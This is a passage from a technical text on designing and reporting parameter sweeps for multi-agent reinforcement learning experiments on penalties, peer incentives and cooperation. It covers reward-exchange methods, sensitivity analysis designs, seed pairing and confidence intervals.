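Cooperating against a cooperator is at least as good as defecting when R + 2x ≥ T − x, or x ≥ (T − R)/3. Cooperating against a defector is at least as good when S + x ≥ P, or x ≥ P − S. The token must therefore be at least the larger of P − S and (T − R)/3. In the paper's example, with T = 0, R = −1, P = −2 and S = −3, these are 1 and 1/3, so the token must be at least 1.

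A token of exactly 1 only just meets this bound, because cooperating with a defector then gives −3 + 1 = −2, the same as defecting. The bound is stricter than necessary for mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium. With a token between 1/3 and 1, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, as in a Stag Hunt.

MATE originally used a token value of 1, and Altmann and colleagues note that other work on peer incentives used the same value without further analysis. That value suits their example, but doubling the payoffs doubles the bound.

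A token can also be too large. *MEDIATE* (Altmann, Winter and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven token values from 0 to 8 in the Coin Game. A value of 1 worked well with the usual rewards but failed when all the game's rewards were divided by 10. In a later comparison on the smaller rewards, with eight seeds, agents with a token of 1 took their own coins 69% of the time, compared with 50% for ordinary learners and up to 97% for agents that adjusted the token to their own value estimates.

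This failure probably occurred because the exchange of tokens outweighed the game's own rewards. The average payoffs in the 2026 paper give a lower bound of 0.5 for the two-agent Coin Game, which falls to 0.05 with the smaller rewards. A token of 1 is then ten times the reward for a coin and 20 times the bound, so the bound can't explain the failure.

### Exchanging reward differences

Altmann and colleagues' own method, Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange (DRIVE), replaces the fixed token with a difference between rewards. After each step of the game:

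1. Each agent checks whether its reward plus the discounted value of its new situation is at least the value it had estimated for its old one. If so, it sends its reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own average reward in the current training epoch and sends back the difference.
3. Each agent adds the lowest difference it received to its reward and subtracts the lowest difference it sent. It learns from the result.

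Suppose one agent in the running example always exploits the other. The exploiter sends 5. The victim's average is 0, so it returns 0 − 5 = −5. The exploiter then learns from a reward of 5 − 5 = 0 and the victim from 0 + 5 = 5, so T and S are swapped. When both agents steadily cooperate or defect, the differences are zero, so their rewards don't change. Cooperating now gives more than defecting, with 3 rather than 0 against a cooperator and 5 rather than 1 against a defector.

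According to the paper's first theorem, this makes cooperation the dominant action in any two-player Prisoner's Dilemma. The proof assumes that both agents follow the protocol and that the victim's average has already fallen to S. But after a long period of mutual cooperation, the victim's average is still about 3, so the victim returns 3 − 5 = −2 and the defector learns from a reward of 3, the same as for cooperating. A first defection therefore gains or loses the defector almost nothing.

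The theorem concerns incentives, and Altmann and colleagues state that it doesn't guarantee that learning converges to cooperation. It also relies on defectors reporting their rewards. According to the paper's analysis, a defector that reports nothing keeps T. An agent facing a defector that always defects but reports honestly would learn to keep cooperating, because it learns from a reward of 5 even though its payoff in the game is 0.

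A further theorem shows that cooperation remains dominant when all agents' rewards go through the same positive scaling and shift, because the reward differences scale with them. This can fail if the change differs between agents. Suppose only the second agent's payoffs in the running example are ten times as large. During steady mutual cooperation, the agents earn 3 and 30, and the exchange turns the second agent's 30 into 30 − 27 − 27 = −24. If it defects, it learns from about 50 − 47 = 3, so DRIVE now favours defection, even though rescaling one player's payoffs leaves the equilibria of the original game unchanged.

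### Experiments with changing rewards

Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs from 0 to −3, in the Coin Game with two and four agents, and in Harvest, where twelve agents share apples that stop growing back if they pick them all. They ran every method 20 times for 4,000 epochs of ten episodes each. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE with a token of 1 cooperated most in the Coin Game and Harvest. The experimenters then multiplied the rewards by a factor that changed during training:

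| Change | Factor | DRIVE | MATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear increase | 1 to 5 | Little affected | Deteriorated except in Harvest |
| Exponential decay | 1 to 0.02 | Little affected | Deteriorated |
| Stepwise increase | 10, plus 1 every 1,000 epochs | Little affected | Deteriorated |
| Fading oscillation | Starts at 1, falls to zero three times | Brief dips, then recovery | Deteriorated without recovering |

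In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the smallest sufficient token equals the factor. Under the linear increase, a token of 1 becomes too small almost immediately, and after epoch 2,000 mutual cooperation is no longer a one-round equilibrium. Under exponential decay, the token always exceeds this minimum, but MATE still deteriorated, as it did in the Coin Game with smaller rewards. These tests provide little evidence about shifts, because the only shift tested was a constant of 0.001 in the oscillating case.

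Learned incentives did not solve the problem. Agents using Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO) cooperated in the original Prisoner's Dilemma but not after Altmann and colleagues rescaled the game's payoffs. When rewards changed, LIO's performance held up in the four-agent Coin Game but deteriorated elsewhere. One reason is that its incentives were capped, at 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The gain from defecting in that game equals the scaling factor, so under the stepwise increase even the largest incentive was too small to offset it from the start.

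Inequity aversion, which lowers an agent's reward when it earns more or less than others, failed both before and after the rescaling. The scale of the rewards can't explain this, because the penalties are proportional to differences in reward. An exploiter's penalty is β(T − S), so mutual cooperation is a one-round equilibrium only when β is at least (T − R)/(T − S), which is 1/3 here. The experiment used β = 0.05, so an exploiter gained T − R = 1 and lost only 0.15.

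Altmann and colleagues chose the shared training settings using unchanged rewards and did not retune the token or the maximum incentive for the new scales. The results show that such constants don't transfer between scales, but not that MATE or LIO would fail with constants suited to the new rewards.

### Normalising rewards

Normalising the returns is a simpler remedy. All the methods that Altmann and colleagues ran themselves subtract the mean from an agent's returns in each epoch and divide by their standard deviation. Multiplying every reward by 5 multiplies the returns and their standard deviation by the same factor, so the update stays the same. Adding a constant to every reward also leaves the update unchanged, provided every episode has the same length.

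Normalisation protects the learning rate and the clipping limit from a change of units, but it does not make defectors cooperate. Altmann and colleagues point out in a shorter version of the paper that, with a fixed token, the ratio of incentives to rewards still changes. If the game's payoffs grow fivefold and the token stays at 1, the token is a fifth of its former relative size, both before and after normalisation.

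Normalisation can also hide a real change in the stakes. Suppose an agent cooperates and defects equally often in single rounds against a partner that always cooperates. With a fine of f, it earns 3 for cooperating and 5 − f for defecting. For any fine above 2, the normalised rewards are +1 for cooperating and −1 for defecting. Fines of 2.01 and 300 therefore produce the same update, and a sweep over f would show a sudden jump at 2 followed by a flat line. In practice, other variation in the returns makes the jump less abrupt, but the agent still responds less to the size of the fine than its raw rewards would suggest.

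If payoffs shrink towards zero while measurement noise stays the same, dividing by the standard deviation also amplifies the noise. Because each agent subtracts its own mean, an exploiter that averages 5 and a victim that averages 0 both have normalised returns averaging zero, and the payoff gap is visible only in the raw rewards.

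## Designing a sensitivity sweep

A sensitivity sweep repeats the same experiment over many values of one or more constants, and its design depends on who will set those constants in practice. If the designer doesn't control them, as when a regulator decides the fine, the experimenter needs to know the outcome at every plausible value, including those at which cooperation fails. If the designer does control them, finding one good value is enough, so most runs can go to promising candidates. Tang and colleagues swept a grid of fines and costs to map the outcomes, while Schmid and colleagues swept penalty values to find a good one.

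The fine that performs best in a sweep may have done so by luck. Suppose the size of the fine makes no difference and half of all runs end in cooperation. If a designer tries 20 fines with five seeds each, there is a 47% chance that all five runs end in cooperation for at least one fine. The designer should therefore rerun the winning value with new seeds and judge it by those runs alone.

For models in general, IMMM-SFA's *Sensitivity Analysis* lists three common uses: ranking inputs by their influence, finding inputs with so little influence that modellers can hold them constant, and mapping which input values lead to which outcomes. Mapping matters most for penalty sweeps, because a fine can have no effect in one range and reverse the outcome in another.

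### Range and axes

The range should cross every threshold that the experimenter can calculate in advance. For the running example with an outside fine and γ = 0.4, these are:

| Fine | What changes at this value |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | Grim trigger becomes an equilibrium |
| 0.625 | Grim trigger becomes risk-dominant against always defecting |
| 1 | Defecting against a defector stops paying in a single round |
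| 2 | Exploiting a cooperator stops paying in a single round |

Steps of 0.25 from 0 to 3 put at least one value in every interval. The values 1 and 2 fall exactly on thresholds, where agents are indifferent and chance can decide the result, so replacing them with 0.9, 1.1, 1.9 and 2.1 is better, for a total of 15 fines. Learning agents often don't switch at the calculated thresholds, so if the outcome is still changing at 3, the range is too short.

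Dividing the fine by T − R, the gain from exploiting a cooperator, makes experiments comparable. In Zhao and colleagues' population, cooperation jumped at an expected fine of about 1.25 times the gain. In Tang and colleagues' public goods game, the combined fine from four punishers ranged from 0 to 14 times the gain, in steps of 1. Eleven of the 15 fines were at least four times the gain, and none fell between one and two times the gain, where Zhao and colleagues saw cooperation jump.

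This ratio alone does not determine which game a fine produces. A moderate fine turns the running example into Chicken but turns the game with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0 into a Stag Hunt. The experimenter should also report (P − S)/(T − R), which is 0.5 in the first game and 2 in the second, and c/(T − R) if punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff by c. For a miscoordination penalty, the natural ratio is |k| divided by the reward for success. The scale of the payoffs also affects learning, so the experimenter should keep T − R the same in every cell unless its size is under study.

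A first pass with evenly spaced values shows roughly where the outcome changes and where to add runs. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, studied cooperators and defectors that learn where to move on a ring. They crossed 15 learning rates for cooperators with 15 for defectors, from 0.00625 to 0.8, with at least ten seeds per cell. In some cells the agents formed bands that travelled around the ring. In a finer sweep with the defectors' rate fixed at 0.05, the number of runs with travelling bands rose from 0 to 19 out of 20 as the cooperators' rate increased from 0.079 to 0.126. This is a 1.6-fold increase in the learning rate, compared with the 128-fold range covered by the main grid.

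### Why changing one constant at a time fails

The simplest sweep picks a starting point and changes each constant separately while keeping the others fixed. Suppose cooperation appears only when the fine is high and the cost of punishing is low. What the experimenter finds then depends on the starting point:

| Starting point | Changing only the fine | Changing only the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Low fine, high cost | No effect | No effect |
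| Low fine, low cost | Cooperation appears | No effect |
| High fine, high cost | No effect | Cooperation appears |
| High fine, low cost | Cooperation disappears | Cooperation disappears |

An experimenter who starts from a low fine and a high cost, and changes one at a time, would wrongly conclude that neither constant matters. Running all four combinations takes only one more cell and gives the right answer.

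Sobol indices measure how much of the variation in the outcome each constant accounts for when all of them vary. Let Y be the outcome and X₁, X₂ and so on the constants. The first-order index of constant i is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y),

where E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average outcome at a given value of that constant, taken over all values of the others. The total index is

STᵢ = E[Var(Y | all constants except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y),

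the share of the variance that remains, on average, when every other constant is known. The difference STᵢ − Sᵢ measures how much constant i acts through interactions, as *Assessing Ranking and Effectiveness of Evolutionary Algorithm Hyperparameters* (2022) explains.

In the example, let Y be 1 for cooperation and 0 otherwise, with all four combinations equally likely. The mean of Y is 1/4 and its variance is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. The average outcome is 1/2 with a high fine and 0 with a low fine, so the variance of these averages is 1/16. The first-order index of the fine is (1/16)/(3/16) = 1/3, and the cost has the same index by symmetry. The interaction accounts for the remaining third of the variance, so each constant's total index is 2/3.

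The indices also depend on the range of values swept. In Tang and colleagues' grid, if each cell is scored 1 for full cooperation and 0 otherwise, the fine alone accounts for 90% of the variance, the cost alone for less than 1%, and their interaction for 9%. If the grid had stopped at a fine of 0.3, the shares would have been 75%, 6% and 19%. A finding that the cost "hardly matters" therefore partly reflects how many high fines the experimenters included.

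With more constants, one-at-a-time designs miss almost all of the possible combinations. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010) introduced a geometric argument for this, which Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues restate in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017). If each constant is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the combinations form a cube. The design starts at the centre and changes one constant at a time by up to 1/2, so it can reach the middle of a face but never a corner. Every point it tests therefore lies within the largest sphere that fits in the cube. That sphere fills 79% of the space with two constants, 52% with three, 16% with five and 0.25% with ten. The design covers even less than this, because it tests points on only a few lines through the sphere.

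Saltelli and colleagues also explain why researchers still vary one input at a time. Any change in the result must come from that input, and varying several inputs together is more likely to crash the model. The first advantage is real, and a one-at-a-time sweep is a good way to see how the result changes with one input. But it shows this only for the chosen values of the other constants.

### A pricing experiment

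A well-known experiment from 2020 combines both kinds of design. *Beyond Human Intervention* (Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz, 2025) replicated part of it. In the original experiment, two Q-learners repeatedly set prices for competing products, and the outcome was their profit gain, on a scale from 0% at the competitive level to 100% at the monopoly level. The experimenters crossed 100 learning rates with 100 speeds at which exploration fades, and ran each pair of settings 1,000 times. The average profit gain stayed between 70% and 90% across the grid.

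They then chose one point on the grid, where the gain was 85%, and changed features of the market separately:

| Change | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| Large random shifts in demand | 70% |
| One firm has much lower costs | 71% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |

A regulator can't predict from these results how three firms would behave when demand shifts. Subtracting both losses leaves a gain of 49%, but this assumes the effects don't interact. The experimenters acknowledge that they considered the extensions only separately.

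Even the result for three firms mixes the effect of another competitor with the effect of less exploration per Q-table entry. A third firm enlarges each Q-table from 3,375 entries to about 50,000, so if exploration fades at the same speed, agents visit each entry far less often. When the experimenters slowed the fading and lowered the learning rate, the gain rose to nearly 75%, which removed about half of the third firm's apparent effect.

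Lowering the discount factor γ reduced the profit gain to 16% at γ = 0.35, as theory suggests, but lowering it further raised the gain slightly. The experimenters think this is because γ also changes how much weight new rewards have relative to old estimates, and so how fast the agents effectively learn. Crossing γ with the learning rate would test this.

### Designs that vary several constants together

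Suppose an experimenter can do at most 3,000 training runs and wants to vary five constants: the fine f, the punishment cost c, the learning rate α, the exploration rate ε and the discount factor γ. With ten seeds for each combination of values, the experimenter can test 300 combinations.

A crossed grid includes every combination of a few values for each constant. It shows all the interactions and makes it easy to compare cells that differ in one constant. But each added constant multiplies the number of cells, so the budget covers only three values of each. With fines of 0, 1.5 and 3, the grid has only one value in the Chicken range and none between 0 and 1.

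Latin hypercube sampling spreads the values of each constant evenly across its range. For 300 cells, the experimenter divides each range into 300 equal intervals, draws one value from each interval, and combines the values of different constants at random. If fines range from 0 to 3, each interval of 0.01 contains one sampled fine. But hardly any two cells differ in only one constant, so the experimenter has to fit a statistical model to estimate the effect of the fine.

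Morris screening is a one-at-a-time design repeated from many random starting combinations. Each repeat, called a path, changes every constant once in random order and records how much the outcome changes per unit of each step. A large average absolute change marks an influential constant, and a large standard deviation marks one whose effect is curved or depends on the other constants. In the example of the high fine and low cost, raising the fine changes cooperation by 1 when the cost is low and by 0 when the cost is high, so both the average and the standard deviation are 0.5. A path through D constants takes D + 1 cells. GAMA's *SIRAnalysis step5*, a tutorial for agent-based simulation software, uses 50 paths through five constants, or 300 cells. It cautions that the results don't show that a constant is safe to fix outside the tested settings.

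Estimating Sobol indices accurately takes much more computation. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025), which applied the method to a nuclear reactor model, reports that the usual software needs N × (2D + 2) cells, where N is the size of the basic sample. *Goal-Oriented Sensitivity Analysis of Hyperparameters in Deep Learning* (2022) describes a version that needs N × (D + 2) cells, but notes that even this can be prohibitive for hyperparameters. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

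| Design for five constants | Cells | Runs with ten seeds each |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, 60 values each | 300 | 3,000 |
| Grid, three values each | 243 | 2,430 |
| Grid, four values each | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| Latin hypercube | 300 | 3,000 |
| Morris screening, 50 paths | 300 | 3,000 |
| Sobol indices, N = 25 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Sobol indices, N = 1,000 | 12,000 | 120,000 |

With N = 25, the error is on the order of 0.2, too large to distinguish an index of one third from one half.

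Adaptive sampling starts with a coarse design and then adds cells where the outcome changes or where a fitted model predicts badly. It can save many runs when only one constant varies. For example, locating one jump between 0 and 3 to within 0.01 takes about 300 evenly spaced fines, but only nine if the search repeatedly halves the interval that contains the jump. Halving assumes that there is only one jump and that each cell clearly falls on one side of it. In a bistable region, a few unlucky seeds can send the search into the wrong half. The first pass therefore has to be wide enough to find every transition, and cells near a transition need extra seeds.

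### Crossing penalties with learning settings

*A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts 16 hyperparameters in DQN and 25 in a later version called Rainbow. Testing every combination of just two values for each of DQN's 16 would take 65,536 cells, so an experimenter has to choose which hyperparameters to vary. The learning rate, exploration and discount factor come first, because changing each of them has changed whether agents cooperate in the same game. Kasberger and colleagues, for example, used a crossed design and found that the effect of a payoff depends on how much the agents explore.

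Sweeps usually give every agent the same settings, which can hide exploitation. In the pricing game, Grondin and colleagues fixed how fast one agent's exploration faded and varied the other's. The agent that explored for longer generally earned more, apparently because it could keep adapting after its rival's behaviour had settled. At least a few cells in a sweep should therefore pair agents with different settings.

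Tuning also matters when comparing algorithms. If a new method and a standard learner both use settings tuned without a fine, the standard learner may fail at a fine of 3 only because its learning rate no longer suits the changed rewards. Retuning it in each cell would rule this out, but testing ten settings with three seeds each takes 30 runs per cell, three times as many as the experiment itself. A crossed design takes fewer extra runs because it already includes several learning settings at each fine. The experimenter can use half of the seeds to choose the best setting for each method and the other half to compare the methods. An experimenter who doesn't retune the baselines should say so in the paper, because the result then describes learners with those particular settings.

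### Starting policies and hysteresis

If every run starts from the same initial Q-values, a sweep can miss a bistable region. To find one, the experimenter should start some runs from cooperation and others from defection, with the same constants. Training at a fine of 3 usually produces cooperating agents, and training without a fine often produces defecting ones, though the experimenter has to check both. The experimenter then changes the fine to the value under test. If both groups end up cooperating, or both defecting, the starting policy doesn't matter at that value. If each group stays as it was, the system is probably bistable there, and runs from random starting policies show how often each outcome occurs.

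Setting the Q-values by hand is quicker but can mislead. In the running example, cooperation is worth only 30 at γ = 0.9. If the experimenter gives it a value of 1,000, the agents may keep cooperating for a long time just because the estimate takes many updates to fall. In the pricing experiment, the average profit gain stayed above 70% for every initialisation tested, and very high initial values with no random exploration led to almost perfect collusion.

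Zhao and colleagues found hysteresis when they varied the punishment cost. Testing for it requires a continuous sweep, in which the agents keep their Q-tables as the fine changes. The agents first train at a fine of 0 until their behaviour settles. The experimenter then raises the fine one step at a time up to 3, letting the agents settle at each step, and lowers it back to 0 in the same way. If there is hysteresis, the agents cooperate more on the way down than on the way up over a range of fines.

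Two mistakes can make a sweep falsely appear to show hysteresis. If exploration has faded by the end of the first step, the agents may never try the other action again and so never respond to a new fine. Exploration must therefore stay constant or restart at every step. If each step is too short, the agents' behaviour lags behind the fine, whether the fine is rising or falling. Doubling the step length should shrink this lag considerably but change true hysteresis much less. The steps of one continuous sweep also depend on each other, so a sweep with one seed counts as one observation, however many fines it includes.

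The 3,000 runs could then be divided as follows, counting each step of a continuous sweep as a run:

| Part of the experiment | Runs |
|---|---|
| 6 fines × 2 costs × 2 learning rates × 2 exploration rates × 2 discount factors, from both starting policies, ten seeds | 1,920 |
| 15 fines, up and down, at both costs and one learning setting, ten seeds | 600 |
| 24 further cells near the transitions, from both starting policies, ten seeds | 480 |

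This plan covers the learning settings in less detail so that it can cover the size of the fine in more detail. An experimenter who doesn't yet know which constants matter could start with a small Morris screening instead.

### Using the same seeds in every cell

An experimenter can give each cell new seeds or reuse the same ones throughout. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, analyses the second option. Let σ₁ and σ₀ be the standard deviations of the outcome under two conditions, and ρ the correlation between their outcomes for the same seed. With n seeds, the variance of the estimated difference is

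(σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀)/n.

The last term is zero when the seeds are independent. Pairing therefore helps when ρ is positive, makes no difference when it is zero, and hurts when it is negative. If the standard deviations are equal, matching the precision of paired runs takes 1/(1 − ρ) times as many independent runs, which is ten times as many when ρ = 0.9.

Sharma tested this in a simulated economy of 100 households, with and without a universal basic income, using 22 seeds. The correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. When the government's objective combined output and equality, pairing the runs gave a 95% confidence interval of −0.052 to −0.027 for the effect on wealth inequality (the Gini coefficient, from 0 to 1). Treating the same 44 runs as independent gave −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

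Sharma suggests that the seed largely determined which of a few tax regimes the government learned, and that the basic income changed the result only within that regime. The seed could have a similar effect in a bistable game. Suppose 50% of runs cooperate at one fine and 70% at a slightly higher one. If the same 20 seeds are used at both fines, and every seed that cooperates at the lower fine also does so at the higher one, the standard error of the difference is 9 percentage points, compared with 15 for independent seeds. At very different fines, a seed may no longer lead to the same outcome, and the benefit of reusing seeds disappears.

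Runs that share a seed can still differ in their random events. In Zhang and Zhao's experiments, runs with the same seed shared the agents' starting positions and the timing of their decisions, but not the random draws behind their actions. If a program takes all its random numbers from one sequence, an extra draw to break a tie, for instance, shifts every later draw. Using separate sequences for the initial values, exploration and environment keeps more of the randomness aligned across runs. Small differences can still grow during learning, so measuring ρ in a few cells first is worthwhile.

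Pairing cells by running them on the same ten seeds improves comparisons between cells but not the estimate within each cell. If those seeds happen to favour cooperation, they can raise the whole curve, and the differences along it will look more certain than the overall level of cooperation.

### How long to train

Agents with lower learning rates need more rounds to learn the same amount. The weight of an initial Q-value falls below 1% after 44 updates when α = 0.1, but only after 459 when α = 0.01. If training is too short for the slower learners, differences caused by stopping early will look like effects of the learning rate. Rarely visited states need even more rounds. With ε = 0.01 and two actions, an agent makes an exploratory defection about once every 200 rounds, so it needs about 20,000 rounds to see the response to 100 of them.

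More training can also reverse a comparison. After 200 episodes, Zhang and Zhao's populations had higher total welfare when both types of agent learned (1,977) than when only cooperators did (1,759). In longer runs with three seeds each, total welfare by episodes 1,400 to 1,600 was lower when both types learned (1,587) than when only cooperators did (1,731). As training continued, the travelling bands also appeared at some learning rates and vanished at others.

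The experimenter should therefore choose a stopping rule before the sweep begins. In the pricing experiment, a run stopped when neither agent's preferred action in any state had changed for 100,000 rounds, or after a billion rounds. A run can meet the first condition merely because exploration has ended, so meeting it shows that behaviour is stable but not that the estimates are accurate. If exploration continues, preferred actions may never stop changing. The experimenter can instead compare the shares of the four joint actions in two successive long windows and stop when no share differs by more than, say, two percentage points.

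The experimenter should report runs that reach the maximum length without settling as a separate category. These runs may be concentrated near a transition, in which case leaving them out would make the transition look sharper than it is. The experimenter should also repeat some cells on each side of every transition with twice the training. If the transition moves, the sweep has measured how quickly agents reach an outcome as well as which outcome they reach.

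## Reporting a sweep and drawing conclusions from it

Suppose an experimenter trains 20 pairs of agents on the running example with the same constants and reports an average cooperation rate of 50%. Three very different sets of runs fit that number:

| What the 20 runs contain | Payoffs per round | Average total reward | Average payoff gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pairs always cooperate, ten always defect | 3 each in ten runs, 1 each in the other ten | 4 | 0 |
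| Every pair alternates between mutual cooperation and mutual defection | 2 each | 4 | 0 |
| In every pair, one agent always exploits the other | 5 for one agent, 0 for the other | 5 | 5 |

The first two rows have the same averages throughout and differ only in how much the runs vary. A designer who deploys one trained pair has an even chance of getting 3 or 1 per agent in the first row and is certain of getting 2 in the second.

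The reader therefore needs the definition of each outcome class and the number of runs in it. In the running example, an experimenter could count a run as mutual cooperation if both agents cooperate in at least 90% of the final rounds, as mutual defection if both defect in at least 90%, as exploitation if one agent's average payoff is at least 1 higher than the other's, and as mixed otherwise. A plot with one dot per run shows whether the classes are separate or the cutoffs divide a continuous spread.

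*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) plots each player's reward in the Coin Game on a separate graph, with one line for each of five training runs. The plotted rewards exclude the extra rewards that a planner gives the players. Some of the runs reached only a minor degree of cooperation, which a single average curve would have hidden.

Reports should also split rewards into their parts. Zhang and Zhao divide total welfare into the benefit from the shared resource, the cost of producing it and the cost of crowding. When only cooperators learned where to move, the resource benefit was slightly higher than under random movement (3,066 against 2,998), but the crowding cost was much higher (858 against 352), so total welfare fell. In a penalty sweep, two cooperators that each earn 3 but lose an average of 1.2 to fines and punishment costs are left with 1.8 on average, less than the alternating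 pairs in the table earn without any penalties.

Each training run counts as one observation of what the algorithm produces. Zhang and Zhao average all the test episodes from one training seed before they compare conditions. Ten trained pairs that each play 1,000 test games give ten observations, not 10,000. A grid of 10,000 agents that learn together is also one observation.

### Uncertainty in each cell

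If 7 of 10 runs in a cell end in cooperation, the true share could be well below or above 70%. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range. With n runs, an observed share p̂ and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

The more familiar Wald interval is p̂ ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). The two compare as follows:

| Cooperative runs | Wald interval | Wilson interval |
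|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 0.42 to 0.98 | 0.40 to 0.89 |
| 70 of 100 | 0.61 to 0.79 | 0.60 to 0.78 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0.72 to 1.00 |
| 5 of 5 | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0.57 to 1.00 |
| 1 of 1 | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0.21 to 1.00 |

The Wald interval shrinks to a single point when every run has the same outcome. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) points out that, with zero successes, this implies certainty just because an event did not occur. The problem is common in penalty sweeps, where many cells have the same outcome in every run. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval even for as few as three runs, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also prefers it to the usual approximation for small samples.

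A result is better supported when neighbouring cells all show it. Tang and colleagues ran five seeds per cell, so a single fully cooperative cell is compatible with a true share of cooperative runs as low as 57%. But all 165 of their cells with fines of 0.4 or more were fully cooperative, which would be practically impossible if the true share were 57% in each. The cells at a fine of 0.2, where the outcome changed, lack this support and needed more seeds.

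Detecting rare outcomes also takes more seeds. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a deep Q-network that failed badly in about 5% of runs on a simple navigation task. With ten runs, there is about a 60% chance of seeing no such failure. If 5% of pairs end in exploitation, an experimenter needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

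For averages such as total reward, Patterson and colleagues recommend the bootstrap as a default. The experimenter draws n results at random from the n recorded runs, allowing repeats, and calculates their average. After this is repeated thousands of times, the interval spans the middle 95% of the averages. This interval also has zero width when all the runs give the same result, so the Wilson interval is safer for reporting the share of runs with a given outcome.

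Another common summary, the interquartile mean, drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results before averaging. If 16 of 20 pairs cooperate and 4 defect, it drops all four defecting pairs and gives a cooperation rate of 100%. Patterson and colleagues consider it most useful for summarizing results across a collection of environments, where a few trivial or impossible tasks can distort an average.

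Patterson and colleagues also distinguish confidence intervals from tolerance intervals. A confidence interval describes how precisely the experimenter knows an average, and it keeps shrinking as runs accumulate. A tolerance interval estimates the range that contains a given share of individual runs, such as 90%, and it doesn't shrink to nothing with more runs because the runs themselves differ.

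Suppose 50 of 100 pairs always cooperate and 50 always defect. The confidence interval for the average cooperation rate is about 0.40 to 0.60, but no pair's rate falls inside it. The tolerance interval, 0 to 1, is a better warning for someone who will deploy a single pair, although it doesn't show that the middle of the range is empty. Tolerance intervals require many runs. The range from the lowest to the highest of 46 results covers at least 90% of future runs with 95% confidence, but with ten results that confidence is only 26%.

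### Where a threshold lies

A sweep from June 2026 shows how much can depend on the definition of a threshold. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, studied two agents that play the one-round running example and can respond to each other's internal settings. Each agent controls a number θ, and the first agent cooperates with probability

1/(1 + e^−(θ₁ + gθ₂)),

where the coupling g is zero or positive. (The paper writes it as γ, but it has nothing to do with the discount factor.) With a positive g, an agent that raises its own number also makes its opponent more cooperative. Each agent repeatedly adjusts its number in the direction that increases its own payoff. Agents that start near a 50% chance of cooperating move towards cooperation if

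g > (T + P − R − S)/(R + T − P − S),

which is 3/7, or about 0.429, for these payoffs.

A sweep over the coupling raises the same questions as a sweep over fines, even though the coupling isn't a penalty. Todorov and colleagues tested 100 evenly spaced coupling values from 0 to 1.5, with 20 random starts for each. They defined the critical value as the first at which average cooperation exceeded 0.5, and this value closely matched the calculated threshold.

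The grid limits the precision of this estimate. The tested values on either side of 3/7 are 0.424 and 0.439. If the agents changed direction at exactly 3/7, the rule would return 0.439, so reporting a range of 0.424 to 0.439 is better than reporting either number alone.

Average cooperation above 0.5 also doesn't mean that the agents cooperate reliably. The paper's formula for the learning steps implies that two agents starting at exactly 50% cooperation, with a coupling of 0.45, reach only about 53% after the sweep's 600 steps. The crossing correctly shows the direction of learning, which is what the theorem predicts, but not the point at which cooperation becomes the usual result.

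The threshold also depends on the starting point. If both agents currently cooperate with probability p, they become more cooperative when g exceeds (1 + p)/(4 − p), which is 1/4 near full defection, 3/7 at p = 1/2 and 2/3 near full cooperation. A coupling of 0.7 is above all three, but it doesn't make the cooperative end point an equilibrium. Todorov and colleagues found that an agent there could gain about 1 by changing its own number, and that it could gain nothing when the coupling was 1.5. Anyone reporting a threshold therefore has to state what changes there and from which starting point.

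The following sweep over outside fines is invented. It has 20 runs of the running example at each fine, and all the mixed runs alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

| Fine | Mutual cooperation | Exploitation | Mutual defection | Mixed | Average cooperation rate | Wilson interval, share of runs with mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 3 | 15 | 0 | 18% | 0.03 to 0.30 |
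| 1.1 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 48% | 0.08 to 0.42 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 70% | 0.22 to 0.61 |
| 1.9 | 13 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 83% | 0.43 to 0.82 |
| 2.1 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 95% | 0.70 to 0.97 |
| 2.5 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.84 to 1.00 |

The average cooperation rate passes 50% between fines of 1.1 and 1.5. The share of runs that end in mutual cooperation passes 50% at higher fines, between 1.5 and 1.9, because an exploitative run counts as 50% cooperation in the average but doesn't count as mutual cooperation.

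Neither range accounts for the small number of runs. The highest fine whose whole Wilson interval lies below 0.5 is 1.1, and the lowest whose whole interval lies above 0.5 is 2.1, so a cautious estimate of the second threshold is between 1.1 and 2.1. With 100 runs per fine and the same shares, the range would narrow to between 1.5 and 1.9. Testing more fines without adding seeds would help much less, unless the experimenter assumes a shape for the curve and fits it to all the cells.

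The width of the transition is itself a result. Here, the share of cooperative runs rises from 10% to 90% as the fine increases from 0.9 to 2.1. In Wolfe and Plotkin's model, the boundary was sharp for large populations and blurred for small ones, so a single threshold would have described only the large populations well.

### A single number for sensitivity

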